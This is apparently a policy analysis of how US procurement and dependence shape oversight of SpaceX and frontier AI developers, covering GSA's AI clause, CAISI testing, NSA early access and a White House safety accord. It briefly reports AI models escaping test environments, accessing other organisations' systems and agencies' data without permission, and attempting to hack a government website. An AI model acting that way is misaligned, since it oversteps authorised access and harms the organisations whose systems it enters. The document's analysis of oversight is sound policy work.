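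Grounding a rocket is a much stronger sanction, and the FAA has used it on Starship many times. After the first full test flight in April 2023, which threw chunks of concrete from the launch pad across the surrounding area, the agency required 63 corrective actions, and Starship did not fly again for seven months. NASA was already counting on the rocket for its Moon landing, which suggests that the government's reliance on SpaceX did not make the FAA lenient in this case.

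Falcon 9, the rocket the state uses every month, returned to flight much faster. When one failed in July 2024, the FAA let flights resume about two weeks later, before the investigation had ended. We would expect that decision if officials could not do without the rocket, but an agency that cared only about safety might have made it too. Falcon 9 had hundreds of successful launches behind it, and the failure happened in space, far from anybody on the ground.

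Political ties may explain more of what happened after 2024 than the government's reliance on SpaceX, which was about the same in 2024 and 2025. Between those years, Musk became a senior adviser to the president. He had repeatedly criticised Michael Whitaker, the FAA administrator who oversaw the 2024 fines and left when Trump took office. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to ask Duffy to keep Musk away from the FAA, according to TravelPulse's *US Senator's Message to New DOT Secretary*. SpaceX listed Musk's former White House role among the risks to investors, though mainly because it took up his attention (Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026)).

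Personal favour cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA cleared another Starship flight in August 2025, two months after Trump and Musk fell out. Trump also ordered faster licensing for the whole launch industry that month. A general wish for more launches explains these later decisions at least as well as Trump's friendship with Musk or the government's dependence on SpaceX.

The evidence that reliance softened the FAA's enforcement is weak. It is clearly weaker than the evidence about Microsoft's GCC High, where reviewers recorded that agencies were already using the product. No comparable FAA document is public. But reliance probably did make revoking the Falcon 9 licence unusable as a sanction, because it would have left NASA without an American way to send astronauts to the International Space Station, and SpaceX's managers must have known that.

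### The quarrel of June 2025

On 5 June 2025, Trump and Musk argued in public over the president's tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025, *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions*). Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

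Four days later a GSA official asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts, giving the value of each and whether a competitor could do the work. Officials concluded that they could not eliminate most of the contracts, because the Pentagon and NASA needed them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the review, citing people familiar with it, and *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) summarises that report.

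The review is good evidence of dependence. The president had publicly said he wanted to cut the contracts, so officials had a strong reason to find some they could do without. They had also been asked to look for waste. A finding that a contract is essential does not mean its price is fair.

Musk's threat, like Trump's, would have been hard to carry out. Withdrawing Dragon would have breached a NASA contract that Warren valued at about $5 billion in a Senate letter about the dispute, and it would have put the rest of SpaceX's government income at risk. The government could have sued, held up Starship's licences or tried to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth later threatened to do with Anthropic. Each side could have done the other great harm, but only by harming itself, and neither carried out its threat.

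Warren's wider concern was that the country depended on a single individual for key national security services. A typical large supplier has a board that would stop its chief executive from abandoning its biggest customer during an argument. But Musk was due to hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after SpaceX sold shares to the public, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that Musk's unpredictability had led some foreign governments to look for alternatives to his satellites.

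Eight months later the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for declining a contract term. Declining a term is much milder than threatening to withdraw Dragon, then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the station. Politics and personalities explain some of the difference in treatment, but it also arose because the Pentagon had other AI suppliers, while the government had no replacement for Dragon.

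### How far the precedent reaches

No government is an anchor customer for frontier AI as NASA was for SpaceX. NASA paid 47 per cent of the cost of developing SpaceX's cargo system and ordered its flights years in advance. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards are tiny compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue, and both companies developed their models for private customers. An agency therefore cannot expect to shape a frontier developer by paying for one milestone at a time, as NASA did with SpaceX.

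Agencies can also replace an AI model more easily than a crew capsule, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude showed. A new capsule takes a decade, and NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* shows that the agency still has trouble getting two to work reliably. The Boeing contract is still a warning to the Pentagon that signing eight AI suppliers protects it only if several of their models are running on its classified networks, with staff who know how to use them.

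SpaceX became a frontier AI developer on 2 February 2026 by acquiring xAI, which had absorbed X the year before. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The government now buys rockets, satellites and AI from the same company. SpaceX sells Grok to civilian agencies for 42 cents and joined the Pentagon's classified AI agreements in May.

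Combining these businesses could give the company and the government new leverage over each other. If the Pentagon wanted to punish xAI as it punished Anthropic, it would have to consider how the parent company might respond on military launches. The government could also use a launch licence or a satellite contract to press for changes to Grok. No public evidence shows that either has happened. But a regulator that investigates Grok is now investigating the country's main launch company, and it may hear from the Pentagon and NASA as well as SpaceX's lawyers.

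Private AI spending may also make the government a less important customer for SpaceX. Anthropic, a developer that the Pentagon excluded, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025.

AI would be more like the launch business if much of its computing moved into orbit. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, allowed SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites as data centres in space. Some scientists doubt the plan and others are alarmed by it (PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026)). Rival developers that wanted computers in orbit might then have to buy launches from SpaceX. SpaceX already warns in its prospectus that it "may prioritize our own launch payloads" over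 further government contracts and outside customers, according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*.

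## US purchasing rules as a way to set conditions on AI developers

Federal agencies can attach conditions to each AI purchase, though they have less influence over the design of Claude or ChatGPT than NASA had over SpaceX's early rockets. Since 2024 the White House budget office has told agencies what to ask of AI suppliers, and GSA's standard AI clause took effect for new contracts in October 2026.

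### How a buyer's conditions reach other customers

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that large buyers can raise standards across an industry alongside regulation. A supplier changes its product to win the contract, and if it sells the same product to everyone, its other customers benefit too. The paper's main example is the US military, which has an annual budget of $916 billion and imposes safety, performance and reporting requirements that even foreign suppliers must meet. For AI, the paper suggests requiring companies to meet set risk benchmarks and making it easier for those that do to win contracts and enter new markets.

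Whether a condition spreads beyond government depends largely on what it costs the developer to apply it to all customers. If an agency asks for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer runs the test once and the result holds for every copy of the model, so there is no reason to confine it to the government. A filter that irritates ordinary users, however, could reduce private sales. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue (roughly OpenAI's), losing 0.1 per cent of those sales would cost about $50 million a year. If a separate government version costs $10 million a year to maintain, the developer does better to put the filter only in that version. Developers already make separate government versions, including Claude Gov and Gemini for Government.

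If a developer can't separate its government and commercial versions, for example because a condition affects how it trains the underlying model, it has to weigh the contract against its other business. A condition that drove away more than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's private sales would cost the company more revenue than its July 2025 Pentagon award could bring in. The military's total budget is therefore a poor measure of its power over AI companies. The four awards together could cost at most $400 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of that budget, and an AI developer, unlike a warship builder, has millions of other customers.

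A condition also achieves little if nobody checks compliance. For years the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and many fell short of what they had promised. It then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which has three levels and compulsory verification. Moreira Tomei and colleagues recommend it as a model for buying AI, but concede that compliance is expensive enough to keep some companies out of the market. In AI, that could leave agencies with fewer suppliers and make them more dependent on the large developers that can afford to comply.

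### The budget office's memos

The budget office's memos bind agencies, which pass the requirements on to developers through contracts. They largely exempt national security systems.

The Biden administration issued memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in September 2024. Its strictest terms covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as a system that helps decide benefit claims. Agencies had to get enough documentation from the developer to assess and monitor the system, and were to require the developer to report serious malfunctions, normally within 72 hours. The buying agency was responsible for checking the system, and did much of this using information from the seller.

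An earlier companion memo, M-24-10, dealt more directly with the dangers specific to frontier models. It encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This applied particularly to "dual-use foundation models", the Biden administration's term for models that might, for example, help people make weapons or might themselves evade human control. But the memo did not require agencies to ask, and most of its examples of risk were milder, such as misleading or discriminatory answers. M-24-18's main requirements began to apply to new purchases in late March 2025. The Trump administration replaced both memos less than two weeks later, so there is almost no record of how they worked.

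The first replacement, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses AI as a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone, it must test the system, write an impact assessment, and have the assessment reviewed by a colleague who did not help develop the system. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memo places no direct duty on developers, but agencies need information from them to complete the tests and assessments.

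M-25-22, issued the same day, governs purchases. It bars developers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and it directs agencies to negotiate terms that make it easier to change suppliers. It also encourages them to favour American AI.

In December 2025 the budget office added memo M-26-04, which carries out President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Language models that agencies buy must give truthful answers and be ideologically neutral. Developers must provide their usage policy and a model or system card (a report on how the model works and how it performed in tests), and give users a way to complain about biased answers. The memo sets no pass mark, so each agency decides whether a model is neutral enough. The memo may also help safety, though not by design, because a frontier model's system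 card often includes the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses what the card includes.

| Memo | What it asks of a developer | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-18, September 2024 | Documentation, and prompt reports of serious malfunctions | The buying agency |
| M-25-21, April 2025 | Information for the agency's own tests and impact assessment | A reviewer inside the agency |
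| M-25-22, April 2025 | No training on non-public government data without consent, and help with changing suppliers | The buying agency |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Truthful and neutral answers, a usage policy, a system card and a complaints channel | The buying agency |

Under all four memos, the agency that wants the tool also judges whether the developer has met the conditions. The Justice Department was in that position with Microsoft's GCC High, and it sided with Microsoft.

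### The March 2026 draft clause

GSA put parts of these memos into a draft contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, three days after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have influenced the text, but GSA also had a routine reason to act then, because M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March to update their purchasing policies.

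The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, a civilian counterpart to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. It would also have overridden any conflicting seller or developer policy. GSA's Schedule, by contrast, usually incorporates a seller's standard commercial terms, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the clause would override even terms the government had already accepted.

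GSA also wrote that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's "discretionary policies", but that developers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The limit on refusals therefore applied mainly to safeguards around the model, such as the filters that Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) discusses. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents could have kept refusing them, but the developer might have had to switch off a separate classifier that blocked the same questions. The draft let an agency and a seller agree to revise the licence in an individual order, so they could have relaxed this requirement.

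The draft was stricter than M-25-22 about where AI systems come from. It banned foreign AI systems, including any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with foreign rules.

The data terms were the longest part. Companies could not use government data to train models or guide their marketing. They had to store it separately from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. Their staff could view it only when strictly necessary, and the government would see a log of each access. These "eyes off" terms protect an agency's confidential work, but they would also make it harder for a developer to notice misuse, much as an air gap does on a classified network.

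A contractor had to report a confirmed or suspected incident to the government's cyber security agency and the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until the problem was resolved. GSA took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which is about threats to information and computer systems. That definition would have covered an AI agent breaking into a government database, but probably not a model giving someone working instructions for making a pathogen.

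### What companies objected to and what GSA changed

GSA originally allowed two weeks for comments but extended the deadline to 3 April after a strong reaction from industry. Some of the most detailed objections are in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* by the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors. The Coalition argued that all modern models contain guardrails against harmful output, such as instructions for building weapons. It said that if GSA counted these guardrails as discretionary policies, agencies would be unable to buy the safe models already on the market. It asked GSA to say that developers could keep essential legal, security and safety safeguards.

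GSA went further and deleted the limit on refusals from its revised draft of 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. It also replaced the "any lawful" licence with one that covered only the contract's purposes and the features the company sells commercially. The suppliers' commercial interest in a standard product thus also protected their safeguards. The government had tried to use its purchasing power to loosen limits on use, but it backed down in response to public comments and punished no one. Perhaps civilian agencies, which mostly buy office tools, needed the term less than the Pentagon did and so had less reason to fight for it.

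The Coalition also suggested that GSA ask who controls a model and where it runs instead of tracing the origin of every component. The June draft came close to this by requiring contractors to "maximize the use of" models that met tests of American control. These models could include foreign open-source components or published research that posed no risk of foreign control.

GSA was less willing to compromise on who owns improvements. Under the March draft, the government would own anything a company developed specifically for it, and the company could not use that work for anyone else without permission. The Coalition warned that a contractor that found a better way to make AI safe while working for the government could not apply it to its commercial products. Such a rule would block the process by which a buyer's demands are supposed to benefit other customers. Pullin and colleagues report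 that the June draft still required contractors to assign custom developments to the government.

The June draft was stricter on political neutrality. Under the March version, contractors were to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, but the June draft required them to "ensure" that models followed them. It no longer named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, but it barred companies from introducing partisan judgements through the choice of training data, fine-tuning or system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question). Any developer would find this hard to guarantee because people disagree about which answers are partisan.

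GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause over the summer. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the neutrality duties or the treatment of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to limit the neutrality duties to "commercially reasonable efforts". Contractors also complained about having to pass duties down to developers who might not know that an agency was using their model. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

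### The final clause

GSA announced the final text of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its published regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will bring another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It is binding for new contracts but is not yet a permanent regulation. Officials may also add it to existing contracts, and GSA planned to bring it into the Schedule in November.

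The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, and it normally does not cover a contractor's use of a chatbot for its own internal work. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a language model so that it puts accuracy and objectivity first, which is close to what the Business Software Alliance had requested. Will does not list a return of the March licence. If an agency ends an order because a contractor broke the rules, the contractor is liable for at most 25 per cent of the order's value for removing the system.

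Nvidia had argued that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Contractors now pass the clause's duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. This limit is sensible for a rule about data, but a developer that delivers a model to a prime contractor and never handles the agency's data may have no duties under the clause, even though it would be the company best able to discover or fix a dangerous capability.

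GSA kept considerable power over suppliers. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the company had dealt with the problem. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But without the March licence, an agency has weaker grounds to claim that a restriction in a usage policy conflicts with the contract.

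The government also keeps most of the responsibility for verification. GSA may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours of learning about it, and can show compliance partly through written assurances from subcontractors. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) wanted GSA to disclose its test benchmarks. Developers could then train their models to pass the tests, but keeping tests for "ideological content" secret leaves companies guessing what the government wants.

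In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the phrase could mean very different things to different people and might be a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an official could still use the duty of objectivity to pressure a supplier, though he expected the shorter text to do much less harm than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". GSA had also adopted a test much like one she proposed in July. The test protects records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does.

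The final terms do not seem to have driven large developers away. Anthropic renewed its OneGov deal on 27 October, eight days after the clause took effect.

### The conditions sorted by aim

| Aim | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | No training on government data, separate storage, logged access, 72-hour incident reports | Largely the same | Also protects information about how agencies use a model |
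| Origin | Foreign systems and components banned | American-controlled models favoured, low-risk foreign components allowed | Foreign-control duties need not pass down to fully open models |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Freedom of use | Any lawful purpose, no discretionary refusals | The contract's purposes and commercial features | No reported return of the March terms |
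| Safety from dangerous capabilities or loss of control | None | None | None |

None of the conditions in the three versions falls in the last group. GSA has not asked developers to test whether a model can help make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, or to show that they can keep control of it. M-25-21, M-25-22 and M-26-04 don't require this either.

Three of the clause's terms could help the government oversee AI safety, but only in part. In all three versions, contractors have seven days to tell the government about certain changes that weaken a model's safeguards. The notice could alert officials to a developer that was neglecting safety, but a company whose safeguards were poor from the start would have no such change to report. The government's right to test for "safety" could cover dangerous capabilities if GSA had the experts and chose to use them that way. The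 March and June drafts also required a means for people to oversee an AI system and trace the steps it took. This would help an agency investigate an agent that had gone wrong, but it would not show what the developer's models had done in its own laboratory.

These results partly reflect GSA's job of buying office products for other agencies, which leads it to worry about protecting their data and keeping them from being locked in to a supplier. The administration also made political neutrality its priority for AI purchasing, and it has sought some safety commitments separately, through the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The clause is weak evidence that procurement cannot make AI safer, because GSA has hardly tried to use procurement for that purpose.

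Of the conditions GSA imposed, the neutrality duty is the most likely to affect users outside government. A company can store government data separately without changing anything for its other customers, but a duty that covers how it trains a model may affect everyone who uses that model, because training a second frontier model just for agencies would be very expensive. Giving the government's version its own system prompt would be cheaper, and if "reasonable efforts" require no more than that, the duty will not affect other users.

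GSA could add safety conditions using its existing mechanisms. It could extend incident reporting to cases where a model escapes its developer's control or gives dangerous help, and ask developers for the dangerous-capability tests they have already run. These requests would place little burden on developers, so even a small buyer could reasonably hope to win them, and they would produce information about the same underlying model that private customers use. GSA would still need someone able to judge the answers, and it would have to extend the duties to developers that never handle government data.

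## The US government as user and tester of the strongest models

GSA does not ask developers to test for dangerous capabilities, but other parts of the US government do test frontier models, often before release. Some of the officials involved also want to use the models in their own work. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. In June President Trump assigned the agency's director to decide which models warrant early government access. By December the agency had reportedly asked two developers to pause some research.

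### Early access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as the owners who need to fix them. Anthropic therefore limited access to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations on 2 June, as Fortune (2026) reported.

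Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before making the model available outside the company, according to Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company later gave government partners access and committed "substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers" to securing critical software. On 17 April, Dario Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports from around that time indicating that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model and that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it.

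NASA's use is easy to explain. It had ended at least some of its access to Claude after Trump's order in February, but Lin had suspended that order by April. The NSA's use is harder to explain, because one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was still in force. Pentagon offices had until September to remove the company's products, so the NSA could have kept using what it already had, but starting to use a new model conflicted with the requirement to remove them. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain this. The NSA probably thought Mythos was too useful to do without.

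Although the government wanted Mythos, its lawyers kept defending both designations in court for months after the reports about the model. The designations concerned Anthropic's contract terms, not whether Mythos was safe to release. Anthropic itself limited the release, and Lin's order mentions no conditions that officials placed on it.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May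 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and testers can measure that capability only if the model doesn't refuse. The results show what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got round its safeguards.

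CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. NIST describes the changes that follow from CAISI's tests as "voluntary product improvements". Developers still have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing and please the government, which is also a customer. Some of the testing takes place in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons and attacks. CAISI itself is not a major buyer of AI, but evaluators from across the government may join its tests, so an agency could learn about a model's abilities before deciding whether to buy it.

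Trump added a second testing system on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' skill at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together. Officials had until 1 August to design the system, which largely follows the sequence Anthropic had used for Mythos, giving access first to the government and then to selected companies.

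*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026). The final version says that this part of the order cannot be used to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the final order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release. However, CAISI was already doing such evaluations, so the main change was the NSA's leading role.

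That role creates a conflict of interest, because the NSA is also a user. The order does not restrict the 30 days of access to testing, although developers can negotiate limits on use. In principle, the agency could use that access to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. The order also directs Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Three days later Trump signed the memorandum on AI in national security, which directs the security agencies to speed up adoption "to meet surging demand", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

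The conflict may not make the NSA lenient when it classifies models, though. It gets early access only to models it classifies as covered, so it has an interest in setting the threshold low and examining more of them. An agency that wanted a model quickly would have more reason to be lenient at the next stage, when it had found a problem and had to decide whether to ask the developer to wait.

### The White House accord

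On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

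- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in September that AI agents from OpenAI, a supplier to the government, had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

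The companies had set no dates in September. They agreed some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a staff team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor and announce a schedule for building technical safeguards |
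| 31 January 2027 | Bring in basic company rules for those safeguards, and try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

A company can technically keep its audit promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still be waiting for the findings a year later, because the companies set no deadline for finishing the audits. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as Microsoft did with the outside assessors who examined GCC High. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

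The accord carries no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure for a law, which the accord mentions as a later possibility. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so falsely claiming to have met the commitments might carry some legal risk. The White House could also punish a company informally, but officials would decide case by case which failures mattered.

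No published term makes a government purchase depend on compliance. GSA issued its final AI clause the day before the signing, with nothing in it about auditors or board committees. Anthropic renewed its OneGov deal in October, before any of the six had a deadline. Signing the accord and supplying the Pentagon's classified networks overlap only partly:

| | Signed the accord | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
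| On the Pentagon's May 2026 list | Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, Reflection |
| Not on the list | Anthropic, Meta | |

The accord is aimed at companies that train frontier models, which may explain why Oracle, mainly a cloud provider, did not sign. That explains Microsoft's absence less well, since CAISI agreed to test Microsoft's models. The government could have asked all its AI suppliers for an auditor's report at little cost to itself. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* lists procurement among the tools the administration appears to use to govern AI, but officials did not use it here.

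The task force includes both buyers and regulators. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies use frontier models. One vice-chair is Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's AI contracts, and another is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose in 2025 to lead the Federal Trade Commission. The usual separation between buying and regulating is weaker if the Pentagon's negotiator also helps supervise its suppliers' safety promises.

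### The request to pause cryptography research

Since the summer of 2026, developers had been privately telling officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank payments, messages and state secrets. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken that encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

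The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request then. Abdullahi (2026), in *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*, describes a Reuters report that the NSA was still weighing limits. VandeHei reports that the administration did ask for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed.

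On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted officials about "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That sounds like a polite refusal of a long pause, though the companies may have agreed to a short one in private.

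If the reports are right, the NSA asked companies whose models it uses to stop work they considered valuable. That counts against the idea that a customer is reluctant to restrain its suppliers. But the NSA had its own reasons to restrict the research. It protects American secrets, so it had reason to keep the findings from China, and it breaks foreign codes, so it might want to exploit them first. Confining the research to a small team in close contact with the agency would serve both purposes. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to the newer standards, which will eventually make the weaknesses less useful to its own codebreakers. This suggests that defence was at least part of the motive.

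The government's public warnings were somewhat inconsistent. In a notice that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice of its own, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

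VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or explain what rejection involved. It could mean that officials declined to use a model or that they persuaded its developer not to release it, and only the second would be regulation. The June order creates no power to block a release, so the developers presumably complied by choice. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, they might well hesitate to refuse even a request with no legal force.

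### Whether use softened regulation

The best evidence that oversight softened is that almost everything the US government asked of developers in 2026 was voluntary. Even after models had broken into other organisations' systems, the White House accepted promises that carried no penalties if broken, whereas the European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. US officials had reason to avoid a confrontation because the security agencies wanted early access to new models, which developers could legally withhold.

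The order of events suggests another cause. Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025 (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026), he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The Pentagon made its four large awards almost six months after that. Security agencies had used Claude since 2024, but on a much smaller scale, and nothing suggests that this influenced Trump's decision.

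The administration has also been open about preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach on the day of the accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Biden administration also used voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced a commitment from one more company, when federal purchases of frontier AI were still small.

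If use made the state steadily more lenient, its demands should have weakened as use grew. They became stricter:

| Period | Government as user | Government as supervisor of developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Some use of Claude by security agencies | Trump revokes the duty to report safety tests |
| July and August 2025 | Pentagon awards and one-dollar deals | AI Action Plan promotes faster adoption |
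| April and May 2026 | Reported use of Mythos, classified agreements with eight companies | CAISI agreements with three more companies |
| June 2026 | Memorandum tells security agencies to adopt AI faster | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to partners |
| September to December 2026 | AI-powered website for federal services, renewed civilian discounts | Accord, then deadlines, and a reported request to pause research |

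The stricter demands are still weaker than the legal duty that Trump revoked in January 2025. Models became more capable over this period and caused more incidents, which would have led any government to make stricter demands. The US government might have gone further if it had not needed the developers' cooperation. The table is therefore evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, but it cannot show what would have happened without the purchases.

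Selling to the military does not appear to have earned companies gentler treatment in the accord. All six signatories accepted the same terms, although OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks, Meta was not on the May list, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. This is only weak evidence, because the terms are so light that there was little room to treat anyone more gently. On this record, the administration's general dislike of regulation explains its reliance on voluntary terms better than its purchases do.

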